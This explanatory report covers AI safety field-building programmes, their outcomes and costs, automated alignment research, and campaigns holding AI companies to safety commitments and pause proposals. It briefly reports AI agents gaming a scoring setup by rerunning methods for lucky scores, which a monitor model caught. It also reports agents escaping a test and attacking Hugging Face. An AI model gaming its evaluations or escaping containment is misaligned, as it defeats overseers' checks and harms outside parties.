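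EleutherAI's volunteers could write the code in their evenings but couldn't pay for the hardware, much of which Google and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied. The group's original goal was an open model as large as GPT-3, but GPT-NeoX-20B was about a ninth of that size. In 2023 the group set up a nonprofit with paid staff. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba have since released capable models that anyone can download, so safety researchers depend less on volunteers to build them, though open models also help people who have no interest in safety.

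### Apart Research

Apart Research runs weekend events where teams have about 48 hours to choose a question, run an experiment and write a report. It sets a theme for each event, often with a partner organisation. Reviewers pick the promising teams for a "Studio", where the teams spend four to six weeks turning their reports into research proposals. The best teams then join a fellowship of four to six months and try to publish a paper. People can take part from anywhere and keep their jobs.

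By November 2025, Apart Research had held 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants, who submitted 485 reports. Its 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. One of these, DarkBench, presents a test for manipulative design in chatbots. A leading machine-learning conference selected it for a talk, along with about 1.8% of the papers submitted.

Most hackathon projects end on the Sunday night. Apart intends this, because it would rather give a few teams more help than support every team to the end. A team with a good question can therefore lose its place because its weekend experiment failed. A project that needs a month of reading before its first experiment is unlikely to advance.

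Newcomers can certainly join this research. *Running the Bogota hub* is an account of one site of an Apart hackathon, written by an organiser who had never attended a hackathon before. According to this account, 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published AI safety work.

### SPAR

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, lets its mentors choose the research questions. It grew out of a student group at the University of California, Berkeley. For spring 2026, SPAR listed 137 projects, each with a named mentor. Mentors selected from the people who applied to their projects, then worked with them part time for three months. According to SPAR, mentees typically work 5 to 20 hours a week and need no previous research experience. The mentor is the main check on quality, although teams also present their work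 to organisations that might hire them at a "Demo Day" at the end of the programme.

AI Safety Camp suits someone who has an idea but isn't yet established in the field. Tristan Williams, who led a camp project, doubted that he had enough experience to lead one at SPAR. SPAR suits someone who has neither an idea nor experience, and gives them a supervisor. A project can suffer if the supervisor's day job gets busy, because there may be nobody to take over.

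Although SPAR takes open applications, it also relies on established institutions. Its spring mentors included staff of Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities, so people inside those institutions set many of the questions that outsiders work on. Its funding is concentrated too. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and credits the foundation with "substantially shaping" the strategy behind its new plans (Kairos, 2026). SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one in twelve applicants.

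### Forums, directories and local groups

People usually pass through several of these programmes and find them through shared infrastructure. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum let anyone post a result and get criticism within hours, though obscure posts get far less than popular ones. Directories such as AISafety.com list courses, jobs and groups. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database for organisations to share information about promising applicants who consent. This should make it easier for programmes to find volunteers who have impressed another programme, but it might spread poor impressions just as quickly.

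Local groups offer the in-person company that remote work lacks. Kairos's Pathfinder programme funds university groups and pairs their organisers with mentors. It has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Local groups can also host parts of a larger event, as 15 did for an Apart hackathon in November 2025.

An organiser in Zürich wants to join local AI alignment groups into a European network. The organiser argues that Europe's researchers outside London are scattered, and that a central body could share resources, distribute money and start groups where none exist. Under the plan, a volunteer would first set up a group in one city to test interest with few resources. Successful city groups would grow or combine into national organisations, which would eventually form an international one. The plan has a precedent in the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to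 meat and gives local student groups about $1,000 a year each in basic funding.

National organisations have grown in several ways. AI Safety Bulgaria began in 2024 with volunteers who ran online courses for the whole country, and only later built a group in Sofia. In France, students at four universities worked nationally from the start, and their organisation gave rise to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. A European Network for AI Safety already exists, but according to the proposal it is short of money and has too few strong national members to connect.

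The plan is vague about the last step, in which national bodies are supposed to coordinate more or less by default because their leaders will meet at conferences. PauseAI's experience suggests that leaders can know each other well and still fall out. Members of a research network have fewer reasons to fall out, because they can share a calendar and a list of mentors without agreeing on a message. They would still have to agree on how to divide any funding.

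### What became of the participants

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the most detailed outcome study, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024). Arb surveyed all past participants and got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had replied.

Of those 101 people, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one piece afterwards, not counting the camp project or its follow-ups. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have published without the camp. That left 8 people, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal and another 8 called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking.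 If the camp changed no careers among those who did not reply, the 4 would be 1.6% of all 249 participants. Arb estimated, with 70% confidence, that the camp had changed the careers of 5–10% of participants.

Arb's second filter is a reasonable guess, but it can err in both directions. A physicist with some machine-learning papers may have needed the camp to change fields, while a student with no papers may already have been entering the field. Arb did not judge the quality of anyone's research. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Arb's two directors, including Yagudin, were camp alumni and that the organisers could comment before publication. Holton, who had no such connection, investigated independently. A study that followed applicants the leads narrowly rejected would be more convincing, and SPAR now has enough applicants for one.

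The other programmes mostly count successes. Kairos used an AI agent, with staff checking each result by hand, to find about 80 former participants from all its programmes in full-time AI safety jobs. It believes it is mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers. Apart reports 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, and says it has tracked few of the people who attended at local sites. Both figures probably understate how many alumni work in the field and overstate how many would not be there without the programmes.

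MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort, surveys its alumni. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes replied, a response rate of 46%. According to MATS, 78% of them were working on alignment or on the control of AI systems. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing such work, the true share would be 36%. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented among them.

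Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. SPAR now accepts nearly 600 part-time trainees in a single round, so many of them will not find a job in the field unless the field grows quickly.

### The cost of one additional researcher

The cost of bringing one more researcher into the field is

budget ÷ (participants × share who enter the field × share of those who would not have entered otherwise).

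Arb assumed a camp of about 100 participants and an annual budget of between $60,000 and $300,000. In its tracking data, 21% of participants enter the field. Eight of those 21 people had no earlier research experience, so if the camp brought in those eight, it accounts for 38% of the entrants. If it brought in only the people who called it pivotal in the survey, that share would fall to about 8%.

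| Share who would not have entered otherwise | Additional researchers | Cost of each on a $60,000 budget | Cost of each on a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | $2,900 | $14,300 |
| 38% | 8 | $7,500 | $37,500 |
| 8% | 1.7 | $36,000 | $179,000 |

The last term alone changes the answer more than twelvefold, and nobody has measured it well. For comparison, Arb found that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid an average of $53,000 a year for a person to train in AI safety and about $80,000 a year to support a researcher. The camp looks cheap in the first two rows, but in the last row, on the larger budget, it costs more than three times as much as a year's training grant.

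The budget also omits most of the labour. A lead who works ten hours a week for fourteen weeks gives 140 hours. According to AI Safety Camp, the ninth camp had 26 projects, so at that rate its leads would have given about 3,600 unpaid hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, not counting their teams' time. A donor can ignore these hours, but they matter to the field if some of the leads would otherwise have been doing their own research.

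Apart puts the average cost at $12,500 for a hackathon, $1,000 for a Studio place and $5,000 for a fellowship. At those rates, its 45 hackathons, 45 Studio places and 105 fellowships would have cost roughly $1.1 million, or $38,000 for each of the 30 placements. If half of those people would have found such a job anyway, the cost per additional placement doubles to $76,000.

Some alumni say the programmes saved them time, a benefit the formula does not count. Luke Marks, a former Apart fellow who later became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates that the programme saved him one and a half to two years. Ariel Gil, whose work on AI standards began as a camp project, thinks he would have started working full time in the field at least a year later without the camp. Neither counts as an additional researcher if he would have entered the field anyway, but a year gained could still be valuable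 to someone who expects the decisive period to be short.

The value of another researcher may also have fallen since Arb's assessment, which found that funding a new researcher was probably slightly better than funding an existing project. Arb warned that this finding would not hold if the field was short of money rather than people. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, who can run projects and organisations, and much of its new money is for recruiting them. To match even Arb's most pessimistic estimate of $60,000 per researcher, the $50 million would have to bring in more than 800 additional people over two years. That is about ten times the number Kairos has traced so far, although it plans to spend part of the money on other things, such as starting new organisations.

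### Supervision, computing power and model access

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* argues that independent researchers and smaller safety organisations can mostly test their ideas only on models on the scale of GPT-2, while the large companies hold most of the hardware and have become more secretive. It adds that the companies' fellowships and access programmes may lead outsiders to adopt the companies' framing of problems. It proposes a shared institution for AI safety, like the physics laboratory CERN, which would grow out of many small collaborations between disciplines.

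Volunteers have since been able to study larger models. In 2025, AI Safety Camp teams were studying newer models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Apart arranges $400 of computing for each hackathon team, SPAR pays projects' computing costs, and AI Safety Camp budgets up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. This funding does not give volunteers access to unreleased company models, so they usually see a dangerous behaviour only after the public can also use the model.

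Supervision is harder to fix. A mentor at SPAR can commit as little as two hours a week, and at the camp a team of beginners may depend on a leader who is one year into a PhD. Kairos seems to see this as a problem, since it is hiring research managers to help less experienced mentors. The programmes can best reply that a bad project does little harm and teaches a newcomer whether research suits them. That defends the training but doesn't make the results reliable, so readers should treat an unreviewed camp or hackathon report as a lead to follow up.

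### Alumni who join the AI companies

Ellen considers jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and is seriously concerned about jobs at the other leading companies. His list of alumni positions includes a job at OpenAI, a contract at Anthropic, and a job and two internships at DeepMind. He told donors that this would be a reason not to give to the camp. Apart presents a former participant's position at Anthropic as one of its successes. The two programmes would thus disagree about whether the same career is a benefit or a harm. Arb's cost-per-researcher figure fits Apart's view, because it assumes that more safety research is good.

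These positions are a small part of Ellen's list of 43 jobs. In the MATS survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) said they worked on AI capabilities, but that answer describes the work rather than the employer. The objection also applies to safety work, because a company that is nervous about releasing a model may release it sooner if it has more people to fix the model's faults.

A commenter on Kairos's announcement made this argument with numbers, supposing that AI progress at its current speed needs nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. A programme that trains one of each would then increase the supply of safety researchers by a far larger proportion. If companies need both to keep progressing, and safety researchers are scarcer, the programme might speed the companies up. An organiser of a university group replied that safety is so neglected that training equal numbers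 of both would still be worth it, and that Kairos also supports people who go into policy. The commenter thought this missed the point, and it largely does, because the neglect of safety makes an additional safety researcher more useful to a company.

Whether the worry is justified depends on what is delaying the companies. If they would release their models on the same schedule regardless, an additional safety researcher can only make those models safer. If they are waiting for safety work, as OpenAI said it was when it paused training in September 2026, that researcher may shorten the wait, which is good if the problem has been solved but bad if the fix only makes the model look safe. The commenter's suggestion that Kairos encourage people to leave jobs where they think they are making matters worse would help in either case.

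### Duplicated work

Nobody seems to have measured how often dispersed teams repeat each other's research, but it clearly happens. In early 2025 a camp team spent about six weeks testing whether simple detectors could identify deception from a model's internal activity, and found that the detectors were competitive with a second language model acting as a judge. Apollo Research, a safety organisation with paid staff, was working on the same question and reached a similar result.

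The camp team's weeks of work were still useful, because two groups that reach the same answer independently give better evidence than one. But accidental replication goes to fashionable questions, while a surprising result elsewhere may never be replicated. Published project lists, such as SPAR's and the camp's, let prospective project leads see what others are planning. The lists would help more if teams also reported their failures in enough detail for the next team to avoid them. The camp's list of outputs describes some failures, but usually in only a sentence or two.

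### What volunteers can add to automated research

AI agents now do some of the work that these programmes train people for. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study they had carried out through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten kinds of model misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each one, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

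A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 scored 50%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, scores of 80% and 20% give a mean of 40%, while 80% and 0% give zero, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero overall. Chen and colleagues excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

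Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. These people had up to eight hours to develop their ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the best human idea.

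Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. The human baseline was also low on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is more worrying for volunteers who hope to contribute ideas. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents iterate on them, as they did in 30 other runs where the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. A camp team that planned to spend its evenings on a better training recipe for sycophancy would now be competing with agents that cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU.

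The agents need benchmarks to work towards, but none exist for failures that nobody has noticed or that only appear in newer models. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine what the agents find. Volunteers have already built benchmarks. DarkBench came out of Apart, which also organised the creation of hundreds of test tasks for METR. Weekend events that bring in biologists, lawyers and economists are a good way to collect failures that AI specialists have overlooked. Agents may learn to write benchmarks too, but people would still have to decide whether those benchmarks measure anything they care about.

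Volunteers can also check the companies' claims. In this study, Anthropic's model proposed the methods, reviewed the agents' code and looked for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by agents that reran a method hoping to get a better score by luck. It could have missed other cases if it shared the agents' blind spots. Outsiders have no stake in the result, and they can rerun the methods because most of the experiments used small open models. Apart's researchers have done similar work on Meta's cybersecurity tests and gave their critique to Meta's team.

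Outsiders could not repeat the study's final experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an alignment test, against 72% for the released model. Outsiders would also struggle to show progress on theoretical questions with no agreed test, such as whether anyone could control a system much more capable than its makers. AI agents have no obvious advantage on these questions, but a volunteer team has no easy way to discover its mistakes.

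Volunteers can also use agents themselves. At the study's rate, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus GPU rental. AI Safety Camp's allowance of up to $1,000 per project would roughly pay for the agents in one such run.

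## Pressing companies to adopt and keep safety practices

Volunteers who cannot test an unreleased model can still check whether its developer keeps its written promises. They decide what would count as keeping a promise, collect dated evidence, ask the company for its account, and then publish a comparison of what it promised and what it did. If nothing changes, they escalate, for example by protesting or involving politicians. PauseAI roughly followed this approach in its 2025 campaign over Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

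### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* bases its case on two of these commitments. The first was to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The second was to explain how, "if at all", outside bodies such as governments help to assess the risks. The passages that PauseAI quotes do not define deployment or set a deadline for the explanation, and much of the later argument was about those two gaps.

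The timeline below combines PauseAI's file with reports by TIME and by Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did or said |
|---|---|
| 25 March | It released an "experimental" version of the model without a safety report |
| 3 April | Its head of product for Gemini said it had already run safety tests, and would describe them in a "model card" when the model left the experimental stage |
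| 9 April | It did not tell Fortune whether the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test the model |
| 16 April | It published a short model card that did not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | It added a 17-page document that described specific evaluations and mentioned unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | It published a longer report |
| By 29 August | It told TIME that the institute had received the model only after release, and named three other outside testers |

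Google has a reasonable defence on the first commitment, to assess the model before deployment. It says it did so, and the commitment did not require it to publish the results the same day. PauseAI claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of this commitment. Calling the model "experimental" is harder to defend, because within days of the release Google had offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

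The case against Google on the second commitment is stronger. For five months Google did not say publicly whether a government body had taken part in testing, even when a journalist asked. Google could reply that it had promised an explanation but not a date, though such a promise is of little use if the company can wait until nobody is interested.

An earlier promise, which Google made to the White House in 2023, fits the complaint better than the Seoul text. Google said it would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to Fortune (2025), that almost certainly included Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2023 promise specifically mentions the kind of report that was missing, whereas campaigners who cite the Seoul text have to argue about what "explain" means. But Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, so British politicians had more reason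 to care about promises made there.

After a protest at the end of June, PauseAI UK's volunteers emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories from more than ten parties: 14 from the House of Commons, 22 from the House of Lords, and 27 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which outside testers tested each model and when.

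Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. Other companies had similar records. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. When the letter came out, xAI had published no report on Grok 4, which it had released in July. A small group has good reason to choose a nearby target, but someone who read only the letter might think Google was unusually careless.

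### What the campaign changed

The April documents appeared before the protest and the letter, so neither can have caused them. Critical press coverage may have led Google to publish them sooner, or Google may have been following the plan that its head of product described on 3 April.

The letter's clearest result is the information Google gave TIME. The company had not answered an earlier media request about government testing. With a story about to appear, it disclosed when the institute had received the model and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. This met part of the letter's third demand, but only for that model. In its statement to TIME and Fortune, Google said it was fulfilling its commitments but did not define deployment or give a timetable.

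PauseAI UK also notes that Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a few months later, and thinks its letter was partly responsible. The timing is consistent with this, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply that August, and the institute may have pressed for access itself. If Google had normally shared its models before release and Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, it may simply have returned to its usual practice. An account from someone involved at Google or the institute would be much better evidence than the timing.

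Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed regulation. The campaign had just extracted information by citing such a commitment, but that success is compatible with Miller's conclusion. The commitment gave 63 politicians something specific to complain about, and Google's slow reply showed them how little they could do to enforce it.

### An audit of sixteen companies

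Finding out whether Google's behaviour was typical requires applying the same test to every company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for the 2023 pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked in the companies' own publications for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each indicator by the end of 2024.

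This meant 480 decisions. Two researchers made each one independently, giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Disagreeing on one decision in four is a lot for yes-or-no questions about public documents. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledges. For example, one pledge commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams" without explaining how to tell whether a team is empowered.

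The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic on 80% and Google on 77%. Apple, which signed a year later than most of the others, met four indicators (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the reported company scores, because three companies met two of the three indicators and the remaining two can have met at most one each, which makes at most 8 of the 48 possible points, or 17%.

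Companies scored best on the commitment to watermark and trace synthetic media, partly because those that make no audio or image models received all four points by default. Excluding this commitment for such a company would lower a score of 11 out of 30 (37%) to 7 out of 26 (27%).

Wang and colleagues used only what companies chose to publish, and point out that most of the pledges did not require publication. A company with excellent security that it keeps secret therefore scores zero. The audit also cannot show whether a company did something because of its promise. All 16 companies publish what their models can do, but they would probably advertise that without a promise.

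### Commitment trackers and what they can verify

An audit like this takes a research team many months and starts to go out of date as soon as the team stops collecting evidence. Campaigners and small nonprofits have tried to keep more regular records. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, tracked whether the companies that signed at Seoul published the safety policies they had promised. AI Lab Watch, a website started in 2024 by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored developers against his own list of what they should do. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management against standards drawn partly from other dangerous industries.

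| Scorecard | Criteria | Evidence | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's Seoul tracker | A promise the company signed | Published safety policies | Whether the policy exists and covers the promised points |
| AI Lab Watch | One researcher's view of good practice | Mostly public documents and statements | The evidence, though not the weight he gave it |
| SaferAI's ratings | Standards of risk management | Published safety policies | Whether the policy has the elements that SaferAI looks for |
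| Wang and colleagues | The text of the White House pledges | The companies' own publications | Each decision, from its published source and reasons |

A company can't easily call a tracker's standard unfair when that standard is the company's own promise, but this method rewards companies that promise little. PauseAI used it in the Gemini campaign, and it worked because Google had signed a commitment. A tracker that sets its own standard can mark down a company that never signed anything, though readers then have to trust the tracker's judgment about what matters.

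Even a crude scorecard can be useful to campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an index that has ranked technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had given social movements clear, newsworthy material. This shows that campaigners found the rankings helpful, which is easier to achieve than changing how companies behave.

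Critics object that scorecards reward paperwork, and the audit partly supports them. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did things that contradicted them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms keeps some child abuse from being detected. OpenAI had the best score, but in July 2026 its agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. None of the 30 indicators covered whether a company could contain an agent during testing.

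Tracking is still worthwhile, because paperwork gives outsiders something to check. Google said in its model card of 28 April that outsiders had tested the model, which raised the question of who they were. If Google had published nothing, campaigners could have complained only about its silence. The criticism does mean that a high score should be given less weight than a low one. A company that scores zero for insider-threat detection may be secretive or negligent, and it can usually clear up the doubt by describing its programme, but a company that scores a point has shown only that it published a description.

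Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises include a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also suggest that signatories report on their progress after six months. These measures would have settled most of the argument over Gemini, but checking whether a company's report was true would still require access to the company.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

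In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered some of that access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage.

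Amodei proposed that each frontier developer let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, examine how it trained its models, and test the finished models. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for others to do the same.

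Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but warned against letting "a handful of entities" control the technology. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, reshared an interview in which he had suggested that companies examine each other's models before release. Hassabis linked the essay to his own plan for a standards body, which would test frontier models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Campaigners can most easily track the promises from Anthropic and OpenAI, because outsiders can ask who the evaluators are and whether they have started.

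On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and Amodei thought the accord recommended similar steps across the industry. An external auditor may see much less than someone with an employee's access, depending on how often the auditor visits and which records the company hands over. The accord has no legal force, so if a signatory neglects it, campaigners are in much the same position as they were with Google.

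Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank supervisor answers to a public authority that can penalise the bank. An evaluator the company invites in may have to choose between staying quiet and losing access. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that is hostile to the plan, claims that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, the risk of losing such a large contract could add to the pressure to stay quiet. Campaigners could reasonably ask who pays each evaluator, who can dismiss it, and whether it may publish a finding that the company dislikes.

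Amodei offers a more hopeful account of why companies adopt safety practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his recollection, and he gives no figures. If he is right, campaigners might achieve more by telling the engineers a company wants to hire about its safety record than by targeting its customers.

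### Why campaigners want a conditional pause

Evaluators can confirm that a company has slowed down, but they can't make it willing to. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If several companies followed this rule and none had a significant lead, none of them would pause.

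PauseAI (2024) acknowledged that a company couldn't be expected to stop for long while its rivals carried on. Stop the AI Race demands a conditional pause to get around this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*, the campaign wants each company to promise publicly that it will pause if its rivals, including Chinese companies, promise the same. A company would give up nothing until its rivals had also made the promise.

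Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses game theory to describe the companies' position. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to pause or race. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

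If both companies keep their promises, a conditional pause ensures that neither stops alone. Each gets 3 if they both pause and 1 if they both race. But a company would still get 4 if it raced in secret while the other paused. Suppose a company that cheats is caught with probability *p*, in which case the other starts racing again and both get 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average, which is less than 3 only if *p* is above one third. If the company also forfeits a deposit worth 2 when caught, cheating is worth 4 − 5*p*, which is less than 3 if *p* is above one fifth.

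The companies may be in a different position. If A's leaders believe that racing while B pauses could well end in disaster for everyone, they might value it at 2 instead of 4. A would then prefer to pause as long as B did. Its only reason to race would be the fear that B was racing, and a believable public promise from B could remove that fear without a deposit.

Even then, agreement could fail. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which people contributed money to prevent a simulated climate disaster. The participants understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the danger threshold lay. AI companies disagree about where the threshold for AI lies, and some executives may doubt that it exists.

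The commercial rewards make the first table hard to dismiss. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. An executive who privately fears a disaster still answers to shareholders, who might place a high value on their company being the only one that keeps going.

### What would make the promise credible

If each company promises to pause once the others have paused, they can all keep their word without ever pausing, because nobody has to go first. The promises need to take effect together, for instance on a fixed date after the last company has signed. They also need to specify which companies must sign. If every major developer must, one refusal releases all the others, but a lower threshold allows the companies that refuse to catch up.

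The companies would also have to agree on what to pause. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*, Stop the AI Race wants an international agreement to temporarily halt the training of larger and more capable models. People could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work. A limit on size alone would be easy to avoid, since a company can often make a model more capable without making it larger. A limit on capability is closer to what the campaigners want but needs an agreed test. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, is based on such tests and discusses how developers could pause together when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

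Mengesha suggests ways to discourage companies from breaking their promises. Companies could register dated plans with a public authority, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. He designed this registry for emergencies, but it would also suit a negotiated pause fairly well. A registered plan would at least stop a company from quietly rewriting its promise when it became hard to keep.

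Someone would still have to check for secret training runs. Embedded evaluators could do this inside American companies if the companies could not hide work at another site. Stop the AI Race's demand includes Chinese companies, so it also depends on comparable inspection of them. Amodei describes verification as a serious challenge when authoritarian states are involved.

Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals who agree to limit what they produce usually risk prosecution, even if their reasons are good. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, while Altman does not think OpenAI has to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on shared standards. Shared safety standards are legally much easier than a joint limit on progress, so they may have different kinds of coordination in mind.

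### What the companies have said about pausing

According to Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already hinted at support for a conditional pause, and the protest was an attempt to turn those hints into a public commitment. Anthropic has since moved away from the idea. Amodei's September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and his November essay calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Hassabis's standards body might one day coordinate a slowdown, which is perhaps closer to what campaigners want, but he hasn't promised to stop training if his rivals do. Altman and Musk didn't promise this either in the parts of their replies to Amodei that newspapers quoted.

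In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the American government to help develop tools that would let the companies slow down together. Fortune (2026) explained that no single company could credibly slow down on its own, and that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that applied to all of them at once.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, gave the companies' leaders a blunter reply, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*: "They could just stop." OpenAI showed that this is partly true when it paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before a limited release, without waiting for its rivals. That is some evidence that a company can pause briefly on its own, at least just after an embarrassing accident, but little evidence about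 whether one could stop for a year while its competitors kept training. Sinofsky's criticism applies most to executives who call for coordination but refuse the small steps they could take alone.

Another worry is that a slowdown would benefit the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. The American Conservative goes further and predicts a cartel, with rules so expensive that only established companies can follow them. Applying rules only above a high threshold of capability or spending would partly address this concern, because a new company could grow for some time before reaching it, but would not stop the leaders from using a pause to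 keep their lead.

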